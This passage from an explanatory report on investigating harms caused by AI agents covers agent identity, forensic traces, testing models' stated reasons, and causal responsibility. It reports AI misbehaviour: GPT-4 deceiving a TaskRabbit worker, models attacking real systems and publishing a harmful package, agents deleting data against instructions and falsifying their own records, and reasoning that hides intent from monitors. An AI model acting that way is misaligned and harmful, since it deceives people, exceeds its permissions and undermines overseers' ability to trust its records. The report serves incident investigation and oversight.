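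Hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once under the same credential, so a valid login may not show which one placed an order. Sub-agents are also hard to trace if nobody links their IDs to the agent that started them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicated with one another.

People can also carry out an agent's tasks without knowing it. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its GPT-4 model got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher was operating the TaskRabbit site on the model's behalf.

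Such workers could honestly tell an investigator that a person had hired them. Their messages and payments would still lead to the customer's account, but tracing the action beyond that account would depend on how well the site had checked who the customer was. The 2024 proposal lists such sites among the places where requiring an agent ID would be most useful.

### The privacy dispute

Identifying every agent would also make users easier to track. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that less anonymity could threaten people's safety, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. An agent that shops, books travel and writes messages for someone leaves a detailed record of that person's life. Hackers could steal the database that connects agents to users, and governments could demand access to it. For similar reasons, Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual.

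One reply, from Chan and colleagues, is that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can share customer details in a criminal investigation. Sardianos and colleagues likewise propose that each organisation disclose the contents of agents' records only under legal process.

Sealing names does not hide patterns of behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a record of when and where an agent presented a credential can reveal information about its holder, even if the credential itself reveals nothing. Investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, but protecting privacy means preventing those connections. Otsuka and colleagues found no existing framework that both supports investigation and protects privacy.

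This conflict is sharpest for diffuse harms. A court is unlikely to unseal the identity behind an ordinary spice order before anyone knows about an outbreak, and investigators may need to connect many such orders to discover that an agent was involved. One compromise would be to give each agent a stable ID that doesn't name its operator. Officials could notice that the same ID appeared in the supply records of several outbreaks and only then ask a court to reveal the operator. But the ID would also let companies track an agent, and perhaps its user, across transactions.

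## What can an agent's records show afterwards?

Once investigators have traced the spice to the food maker's purchase order, the best remaining evidence is probably on the computer that ran the purchasing agent. Good records can show what the agent did, when, and which message prompted it. They are much less reliable as evidence of why it made a particular choice. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it withdrew a claim about its models that it had based on their written reasoning.

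### An examination of OpenClaw

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They studied OpenClaw, the open-source software that MJ Rathbun apparently ran on. Its harness passes messages from apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp to a language model, usually one hosted by another company, and runs the model's tool calls.

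The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and performed one action at a time. After each action they copied the whole disk, then compared successive copies to see which files had been added, changed or deleted. They also read the source code to work out what the files meant. They found almost everything of interest in one hidden folder.

| Trace | What an investigator can recover | Main weakness |
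|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The model, permissions and message channels, with dated backups of earlier settings | Gives only approximate settings for a past date |
| Session transcripts | Users' messages, visible reasoning, and tool calls with their inputs and results | The model's provider decides how much reasoning to release |
| Memory | Daily notes and a longer-lived file of facts | People can edit the files without leaving a trace in the transcript |
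| Communications | For Telegram, the sender's name, account number and time of each message | Identifies an account, not necessarily a person |
| Scheduled runs | What each timer was set to do, and when it ran | Some runs have their own separate transcripts |
| Helper agents | Each helper's task, start and end | The summary entry may disappear after an hour |
| Runtime logs | The start and end of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it restarts |

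The transcripts are the richest source, and they are fairly durable. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw only renames the file, so a transcript of the spice order might survive for three months. The runtime logs probably wouldn't last that long, and without them investigators would lose a useful check. Each tool call has an identifier that appears in both the transcript and the logs, so a call that is in the logs but missing from the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript.

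Other agents may leave much less. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier examination of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, which had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls. This was partly because nobody had looked for them and partly because newer versions of AutoGen had dropped a logging feature. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a subtler gap, in which a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. Such a log would show that the purchasing agent had searched for suppliers, but not which ones it found. Investigators can sometimes fill these gaps from other sources. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, lists caches and network traffic among them.

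### From the order back to a message, a memory or a timer

Suppose the food maker's agent ran on OpenClaw. An investigator would start at the tool call that placed the order and read the transcript backwards, through the reasoning before the call and the documents the agent had retrieved, until they found out why it had started looking for spice.

The search might end at a message from a purchasing manager asking for a cheaper supplier. It might end at a note in the agent's memory, written weeks earlier, that the company prefers the lowest bid. The investigator would then look for the conversation in which the agent wrote the note. Or the search might end at a timer that made the agent compare prices every Monday. In that case no message came just before the order, and the investigator would need to find out who set the timer.

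When an OpenClaw agent starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instructions it received as coming from a "user", although another agent wrote them. An investigator who found only that transcript might wrongly blame a person.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action into one of four categories: directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. If an agent switches suppliers after being told to cut costs, the switch seems to be derived from an ambiguous instruction, though reasonable people could disagree. Gruber and Hilgert acknowledge that sorting actions this way means interpreting evidence rather than recovering it.

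Investigators can also easily report more than the records support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that made simulated bank transfers and cited their sources with labels such as "in-3". The researchers asked two AI models to work out which record each agent had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on a table matching labels to records, which the researchers had withheld, so the models should have said the evidence was insufficient. One of them, Anthropic's Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of the 28 cases and happened to be correct in 22 of those 26.

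Guessing which source an agent cited is dangerous in an investigation because nobody can tell a correct guess from a wrong one. If the new supplier's name appeared in a directory, a sales email and a price list, and the agent's note cited only "document 3", investigators couldn't tell which of the three the agent meant unless somebody had kept the numbering. Even with the numbering, as Yun and colleagues stress, they would know what the agent cited but not what influenced it.

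### What the examination could not recover

The biggest gap was the exact text the model received when it made a decision. OpenClaw assembles this text afresh each time from the conversation, memory files, instructions and tool descriptions, and doesn't save it. Investigators can approximate it from the surviving files, but someone may have edited those files since.

The recorded reasoning was incomplete too. The companies behind Claude and Gemini return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, sometimes with an encrypted version that investigators can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. But a summary of the reasoning behind the spice order might leave out the one sentence about missing test results.

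The study covered only files on disk, on one operating system. It did not test how long the evidence lasts, which may be the most important question for a slow outbreak.

### Why agent records are unlike ordinary computer records

Digital forensics has long relied on ordinary software behaving the same way each time. If an examiner knows which traces a program leaves when someone deletes a file, finding those traces is good evidence of a deletion. Agents weaken this inference. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes set a timer and sometimes added a line to a list of periodic tasks. A missing timer therefore doesn't show that nobody asked for a reminder.

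They say the variation arises because the model's output is partly random, the text assembled for it differs slightly between runs, and outside services give different answers at different times. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so an examiner can treat them much like ordinary evidence.

The model may also be gone by the time investigators want to test it. OpenClaw records which model an agent used and any switch during a session, but developers regularly update and retire the models they host. Investigators could probably still test the model behind the spice order after three months, but in a Listeria outbreak that lasted several years, the model would probably be gone. A company that ran an open-weight model could avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

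When a long task produces a conversation too long for the model, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. An instruction to use only approved suppliers could disappear at that point, and an investigator who read the whole transcript might wrongly assume that the agent could still see it. OpenClaw marks where compaction happened, which helps investigators avoid this mistake. But people can also blame compaction without checking whether it was the cause. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted large numbers of emails belonging to a director at Meta, who had told it not to act. Compaction is the popular explanation, but AI Investigations, an open guide for people who examine such incidents, notes that this explanation comes from the operator's own reconstruction and that nobody else examined the evidence.

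Finally, the agent itself may have written or altered the record. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Investigators should find out early whether an agent could write to its own record, and compare that record with copies the agent couldn't reach. For the spice order, these would include the supplier's confirmation and the model host's logs.

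The food maker's agent might still be buying spice when investigators arrive. AI Investigations advises revoking a harmful agent's credentials first and shutting it down last, because a shutdown can destroy evidence. It also says there is no standard yet for preserving the state of an agent's session.

### Anthropic's change of mind

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the three intrusions by its models as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

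In September Anthropic withdrew the claim. It said it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had read evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

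Anthropic changed its mind because it tested the models' explanations, not because it had new evidence of what the models had done. It used four methods that someone investigating the spice order might also try.

### Four ways to test a stated reason

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5's reasoning from the incident in which it published a harmful package on PyPI. The reasoning showed clear recognition of signs of the real internet at only 1% of the model's actions. Anthropic then showed the same tool results, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but seldom did so during the task.

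Models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, so reading their reasoning has limits. The reasoning can also mislead a reader. The monitor that would have missed the PyPI case flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. An investigator might do well to review the agent's actions before reading its explanations.

Anthropic's second method was to cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and collect the model's answers. The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, 75% of the answers were yes. When Anthropic followed up by asking who had given permission, every answer acknowledged that the model's actions were not permitted. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27%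 of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

A model's answers can also be a poor guide to what it does. AISI investigated its July incident by having Mythos 5 resume the task from an edited summary, with simulated replies to every tool call (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The team added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Under many of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the team added a section telling it not to.

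The third method, resampling, tests behaviour directly. Researchers go back to a point in the transcript, change one element, and let the model continue from there many times. If the stated reason was the real one, removing it should change what the model does.

Shortly before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, but this mostly didn't change what the model did. The share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. The belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have contributed to its behavior, but it explains less than Anthropic claimed in July.

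After receiving further proof that the company was real, Opus 4.7 continued to engage the company's systems in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. These results are reasonably consistent with the model's stated reason, that it thought it had permission.

Resampling can also show that an outcome was a fluke. The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. In re-runs from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript alone would suggest good judgement, but it records only one of many things the model might have done. A small number of re-runs can also miss possible behaviours. One that occurs 5.5% of the time has a 32% chance of not appearing in 20 re-runs, and an investigator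 would need 53 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Resampling has weaknesses. The edited transcript and the simulated replies from outside systems may be unrealistic. Harmful steps earlier in the transcript also make the model more likely to continue in the same way. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope immediately before its next step, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Resampling also requires good records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models, lists the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum.

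The last method was to study the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into sentences and another that scores how closely they resemble those associated with particular words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. But that tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. Outside investigators usually couldn't use this method on a closed model without the developer's help.

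Researchers disagree about which method to trust most. Anthropic relies most on written reasoning and follow-up answers, because people have more experience interpreting them. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, found that changing the model's instructions or surroundings was by far the most effective way to check an explanation. In one of their tests, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. It raised concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered this to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

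Aditya and Gerson seem to have the better argument for questions like the spice order. Anthropic's July mistake came from trusting written reasoning, and investigators need to know which facts changed the agent's choice. They should still test combinations of changes, because Aditya and Gerson could detect some causes only after removing stronger ones.

### What a full transcript would settle about the spice

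A complete transcript would show whether an agent or a clerk chose the supplier, which account sent the instruction to cut costs, and whether the agent asked for test results. It might also show how much the purchasing manager knew. With some models, OpenClaw hides reasoning and tool calls from the user, so the manager might have seen only a short message reporting a saving.

Re-runs could then test the agent's explanation. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose the new supplier mainly for its record of punctual deliveries. Investigators re-run the decision 100 times with the saved supplier listings, and the agent picks the new supplier 80 times. It does so 78 times in 100 when they remove the delivery record, and 20 times in 100 when they instead remove the instruction to cut costs. With samples of this size, the delivery record might still have raised the chance of picking the new supplier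 by as much as 13 percentage points, but the instruction clearly mattered far more. The re-runs would also show that the agent, given the same information, would have kept the old supplier about one time in five.

None of this would show whether the delivered lot was contaminated. The transcript would probably end with an order confirmation, days before the spice was shipped. Investigators would need a laboratory test of the spice and delivery records connecting the tested lot to that order. They would also need to know whether the old supplier's spice was clean.

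## Which agent caused the harm when several contributed?

Re-running the purchasing agent's decision can show why it switched to the cheap spice, but the agents that accepted the supplier's papers and scheduled the truck also contributed. Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when one agent caused the harm, but when several did, it can lead to the conclusion that none of them did.

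### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the food maker has two purchasing agents, A and B. Each orders a contaminated lot of spice from a different supplier, and the factory blends the lots. Either lot alone would have made the same people ill. Removing just one order would not have prevented the illnesses, so neither order is a but-for cause. This is overdetermination, in which two or more events would each have been enough to produce the harm.

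The but-for test can also fail because of a backup agent that never acts. Suppose the food maker has set up B to buy the same spice if A doesn't. A orders the spice, so B does nothing. A's order is still not a but-for cause of the harm, because B would have bought the spice if A hadn't.

In cases of pre-emption, one act prevents another from taking effect. Suppose both agents order contaminated spice, but A's arrives first and goes into the whole batch, while B's stays in the storeroom. The patients ate only A's spice, but without A's order the factory would have used B's.

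Omissions are also difficult because the log contains no action to remove. If the second firm's agent never asked for test results, an investigator has to imagine adding the request, and must first decide which agent should have made it. No other agent asked for the results either, so asking whether an agent's silence caused the harm makes sense only if that agent had a duty to ask.

Which agent caused the harm can depend on how investigators describe the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) adapts an example by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which factories choose which lake to pollute. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, one factory could have prevented it alone by dumping its waste in Lake A. If the harm is the death of fish in any of the three lakes, that choice would not have prevented it, and some sequences of decisions leave no single factory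 responsible. Similarly, the order from the new supplier is clearly a but-for cause of "60 people fell ill from the new supplier's spice", but it may not be a but-for cause of "60 people fell ill" if the old supplier's spice was contaminated too.

### Two tests that handle these cases

Legal scholars developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that event.

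In the overdetermined case, A's order, the factory's use of A's lot and the patients' meals were together enough to cause the illnesses, and without A's order the other two would not have been. A's order is therefore a cause, even though B also placed an order, because B's order isn't part of that set. By the same reasoning, B's order is a cause too. An idle backup is not a cause, because it placed no order and only conditions that occurred count under the test.

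Halpern published a related test in 2015, modifying a definition he had developed with Judea Pearl. An investigator holds some facts as they actually were and then asks the but-for question. In the idle-backup case, the investigator keeps B idle and removes A's order, and nobody falls ill, so A's order was a cause.

To apply the modified Halpern-Pearl definition formally, an investigator describes the incident with variables, such as whether an agent placed an order, and equations for how each variable depends on the others. A set of events X is an actual cause of a harm φ if it meets three conditions:

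1. X and φ both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding W at its actual values prevents φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test. In the overdetermined case, no choice of W makes A's order a cause by itself, because B's order is enough to make people ill. Removing both orders prevents the illnesses, so the pair is the cause and each order is part of it. In the pre-emption case, the investigator holds fixed the fact that the factory never used B's lot. Removing A's order then prevents the illnesses, which makes A's order a cause by itself and rules out B's.

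That result requires the causal model to include a variable for whether the factory used B's lot. An investigator whose model contained only the two orders would mistake pre-emption for overdetermination. Sardianos and colleagues object more broadly that the definition assumes a causal model but provides no method for recovering one from unreliable evidence.

How much responsibility each agent bears also depends on the definition of causation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested several definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition often violated two properties that the researchers propose any good definition should have. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending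 on how the researchers calculated responsibility.

### Dividing the harm

Investigators may also want to know how much each agent contributed. One approach starts with v(S), the harm averted by removing a set of agents S. Sardianos and colleagues define v(S) as the probability of the harm in a faithful re-run minus its probability when S is absent and the remaining agents can respond. If the harm is certain in a faithful re-run, v(S) is the probability that removing S prevents it.

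With two agents there are three values to find: v for A alone, for B alone, and for both.

| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Shapley shares | Synergy residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent's act is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| The harm requires both acts | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Only A's act matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| A acts and B is an idle backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

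An agent's Shapley share, a measure from game theory, is the additional harm that its removal averts, averaged over every order in which the agents could be removed one at a time. If A's act and B's act were each enough to cause all the harm, removing A first averts nothing, and then removing B averts everything. Removing B first gives the opposite result, so each agent's share is one half.

If the harm requires both acts, removing A first averts all of it and leaves nothing for B's removal to avert. Averaging over both orders of removal gives each agent a share of one half, the same as when either act is enough. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defends Shapley shares partly on the ground that an agent's share doesn't fall when its influence grows. But the shares don't show how many agents someone would have had to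 stop to prevent the harm. Stopping either one would have been enough if the harm required both acts, but not if either act could cause it alone.

Sardianos and colleagues therefore add the synergy residual:

(v(all) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all).

The residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 if either act is enough to cause the harm, and (1 − 2) / 1 = −1 if the harm requires both. A value near 1 means that the agents caused the harm together but none was individually decisive. The residual is meant to expose what Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no agent is a but-for cause. It rises in such cases, but a high value doesn't show intent, because companies also run redundant agents to keep a service working.

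The synergy residual can also miss a mixture of the two patterns. Suppose the spice reaches the factory only if the purchasing agent orders it and at least one of two checking agents approves the supplier's papers, and both approve. Removing the purchasing agent or both checkers averts the harm, but removing only one checker does not. The residual is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, the same as for a single culprit, although the Shapley shares are two thirds for the purchasing agent and one sixth for each checker. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in mixed cases.

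Other measures would divide the same harm differently. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a party's responsibility on how much removing that party would lower the probability of the harm and on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining share goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that had the power to close the gap and failed to. In an overdetermined case, removing either party alone would not lower the probability, so both would get zero and the institutions would bear all the responsibility. That seems too lenient on two companies that each bought contaminated spice.

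### The idle backup

The table gives the same numbers whether both agents ordered bad spice or one ordered it while the other, B, stood idle. B gets a Shapley share of one half even when idle, because v includes how the remaining agents would respond if one were removed. It therefore measures what B would have done as well as what B did.

Sardianos and colleagues calculate a second effect, v_W(A), by removing A while keeping a chosen set of events W as it was. This separates the cases. If B was an idle backup, removing A while keeping B idle prevents the harm, so v_W(A) is 1. If B also ordered contaminated spice, people still fall ill when A is removed and B's order is kept, so v_W(A) is 0. An investigator would then have to look for a joint cause.

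Averages are misleading here because they include situations that never arose. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared two such averages, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf scores, with exact responsibility for individual incidents in recommender systems. In incidents where part of a system had caused an item to be included, the part with the highest Shapley–Shubik score was responsible in 96% to 100% of cases, and the part with the highest Banzhaf score in 87% to 100%. The scores are therefore good for finding a part that is likely to be responsible, but a high score doesn't prove that the part was responsible for a particular incident.

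### Audita

Audita, the method by Du and Chen for auditing accidents among machines, combines the modified Halpern-Pearl definition with records that are hard to forge. It has four main steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends.
2. A "production gate" discards any message whose effect never reached the harm. In the case of pre-emption, B's order would drop out here because the factory never used the spice.
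3. The software finds the smallest causes under the modified definition and grades them.
4. It re-runs the incident without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

The grade is 1 / (|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of facts held fixed. Two orders that were each enough to cause the harm get 1 / (2 + 0), or one half each. If A acted and B was an idle backup, A gets 1 / (1 + 1), also one half, and B gets nothing. These grades are not shares and needn't add up to one. Sardianos and colleagues use the same modified definition but report the number of facts held fixed only as a description of how the harm came about, not as a degree of responsibility.

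Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers and a verifier checked the result. They measured responsibility error, the total distance between the reported grades and the true ones. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers. Shapley shares came second at 0.223, and an AI judge that read the whole record at once had an error of 0.589.

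The AI judge did poorly partly because it could name only one responsible agent, and in 138 of the 145 failures a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. But the comparison favours Audita, because the "true" grades follow the same theory of responsibility that Audita implements. On the smallest of the three models tested, Shapley shares were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

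The tests on accidents are stronger evidence that AI judges are weak. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed no agent, while AI judges blamed one in every run, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. Du and Chen also simulated 74 accidents in which a machine struck a worker during maintenance because an agent had failed to order a halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the agent that had failed to order the halt. An investigator who asked a model to name the culprit from the spice transcripts should therefore expect it to name one even if no agent was at fault.

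All of Du and Chen's physical tests of Audita were simulations based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions: investigators can re-run the software exactly, the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the channel, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility but did not assign too much blame to any agent. Computing time doubles with each additional suspect, and a one-second limit allows about eight suspects.

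The spice case would violate the first two assumptions. Du and Chen also exclude cumulative harms with no single moment of onset. Investigators could treat each illness as a separate event, but they would still need a recorded chain from the order to the patient.

### What no record can prove

Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, an auditor who relies only on the record of an agent's messages and the inputs it acted on cannot have a standard of fault that is both sound and complete. A standard is sound if it never condemns an agent that did its duty, and complete if it catches every agent whose wrong output caused the harm.

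Suppose the second firm's agent follows every step of its checklist and accepts a convincing but false safety certificate. Its record could be identical to that of an agent that correctly accepted a genuine one. Applying a standard based only on these records would mean either missing the wrong decision or punishing good work. To tell the two agents apart, the auditor would have to find out whether the certificate was genuine, which was the agent's original task.

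Who is culpable depends heavily on the standard each agent is held to. When Du and Chen changed only the agents' duties, not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in about 70% of cases. Accepting a false certificate without contacting the laboratory that issued it would be a breach if the checking agent had a duty to confirm certificates with the laboratory, but not if it only had to confirm that a certificate existed.

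Requiring a breach also protects agents from blame when others manipulate them. In each of 600 simulated incidents, a malicious agent with a valid key made a rule-following agent a genuine cause of the harm. Audita never found the rule-following agent culpable, because that agent had breached no duty.

### How well can software find the decisive mistake?

Developers face a smaller version of this problem when a team of agents fails a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. For each run, the benchmark labels the decisive error (the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success) and the agent that made it. The best AI judges at the time identified the correct agent in 53.5% of runs and the correct step in 14.2%.

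Scores have since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best results on the full benchmark as of October 2026, correctly identifying the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the step at fault in 52.7%. Its software first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a browsing agent correctly retrieved a table of films, but four steps later another agent misread it and left out *Demon Slayer*. As a result, the agents answered that two rankings shared five films instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the error to the misreading rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

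DeFA did better on Who&When Pro, in which researchers insert a known error into a run. It identified 85.4% of the agents and 80.3% of the steps in the text runs that Deng and colleagues selected. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap with a method that checks how agents use the information they receive. The method located 31% and 54% of the decisive steps in the two groups of natural failures, but 57% to 81% in the three groups with inserted errors. The natural failures are the better guide to a real investigation, because real incidents don't contain a single, deliberately inserted error.

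A failure may not even have a decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures by customer-service agents, using replay to look for an action that made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. The share of failures with such an action was much higher in some other settings, reaching 87.4% for one set of telecom tasks.

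When agents mostly fail by giving up, the step labelled as the decisive error is usually near the end, so a rule that always names the last step can score well whatever the run contains. This rule was correct for 67% to 96% of failures in three of the groups that Naagarajan and Streif studied. On Who&When, a rule that names the first step in the automatically generated runs and the last step in the hand-built ones would find about 15% of the decisive errors, roughly as many as the best AI judge found in 2025. DeFA's 52.7% is far above that.

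The benchmark's single-culprit labels also leave out agents that should have intervened. According to Du and Chen, in 58.7% of the Who&When runs an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. Audita has no advantage on this benchmark because nobody can re-run the recorded episodes. A version of Audita that only reads the logs identified 40.8% of the agents, slightly fewer than any of the three AI judges that Du and Chen tested.

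These benchmarks are easier than the spice case in one respect, because each starts from a task that clearly failed and assumes that some step was a mistake. The agents that bought, checked and scheduled the spice may all have completed their tasks as instructed.

### Formal measures and human judgment

A jury might not agree with any of these measures. Sardianos and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that software should give courts the evidence and the measure but not a verdict.

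People's judgments also depend on what kind of agent acted. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human and an AI system swapped roles in stories about hacking. When the AI had medium agency, participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever party did the hacking. But the study also supported earlier research in which people blamed an automated system less than a human or a company for the same decision.

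This disagreement means that a Shapley share of one half is a poor prediction of what a court would decide. It doesn't show that the formal measures are wrong, because people may have poor intuitions about overdetermination, and a measure that treated a clerk and an agent differently for the same order would be hard to defend.

### The limits of replay

Most of these methods depend on replay, such as Anthropic's resampling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody should claim that part of an agent's history caused its behaviour without evidence from replay. A person or model that only reads the transcript can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

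But a re-run has to start from the same state as the original run, which can be hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored copies from each. When the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points. At a 20% failure rate, it differed at 20 points. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Comparing only the copies would not have revealed this problem, because they all agreed with one another. Saving the position fixed it. The test used no AI model and the final score never changed, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't yet know how often such errors would alter an attribution.

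Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, make exact replay even harder. Developers update and retire these models, and may not let users fix the random choices. The output can also vary with the other requests the same computer is processing. For their exact replays, Du and Chen used open-weight models and ran one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. For a hosted model, they would repeat the run many times and report a range. Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim at all if the model may have changed too much for that range to be meaningful.

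Even a perfect replay could mislead an investigator. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) studied a simple simulated chain in which an irrelevant step comes before a look-up. The look-up affects the result both directly and through a later action that usually follows it. If investigators change the irrelevant step and let everything after it run afresh, the look-up changes too, so the irrelevant step appears to matter exactly as much as the look-up.

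Reusing the original random choices solves that problem, but it also means that a measured effect of zero doesn't show that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the later action happened to do the opposite of what the look-up indicated. The look-up's two influences then cancelled exactly, so its measured effect was zero although it had clearly acted. An agent that always makes the same choice, such as picking the cheapest supplier, also has a measured effect of zero, because drawing its choice again never changes anything, however harmful the choice was.

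Mahale also compared two reasonable rules for naming the most important step, and they gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. Under the first rule, the most important step is the last one that still made a difference, which was always the final action. Under the second, it is the step with the largest effect, which was usually the look-up. In the spice case, the first rule might point to the agent that placed the order, and the second to the search that found the supplier. An investigator would have to state which question they were trying to answer.

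Physical events are the hardest to replay because the necessary responses were never recorded. If a re-run agent keeps the old supplier, for example, the software can't look up what that supplier would have delivered. In the earlier example of re-runs, the agent still picked the new supplier 20% of the time without the instruction to cut costs. Suppose the new supplier's lot was certain to cause the outbreak, and the old supplier's spice had a 10% chance of causing a similar one. The probability of harm without the instruction is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so removing the instruction would have averted the harm with a probability of 72%. If the old supplier's spice had a 50% chance of causing an outbreak, the probability of averting the harm drops to 40%.

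Investigators can get the 20% figure by re-running the agent. To get the 10% and 50% figures, they would need stored samples of the old supplier's spice or evidence of how often its other customers fell ill.

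## Can statistics tie harms to an agent when records are missing?

If the food maker kept no transcript, investigators can't re-run the purchasing agent's decision. They can still compare illness rates between people who ate food made with ingredients the agent bought and people who didn't. This comparison can show that the agent raised the number of illnesses, but it rarely shows which people the agent made ill. It can also implicate a harmless agent, especially if investigators compare thousands of agents and pick the one with the highest illness rate.

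### More illnesses, but whose?

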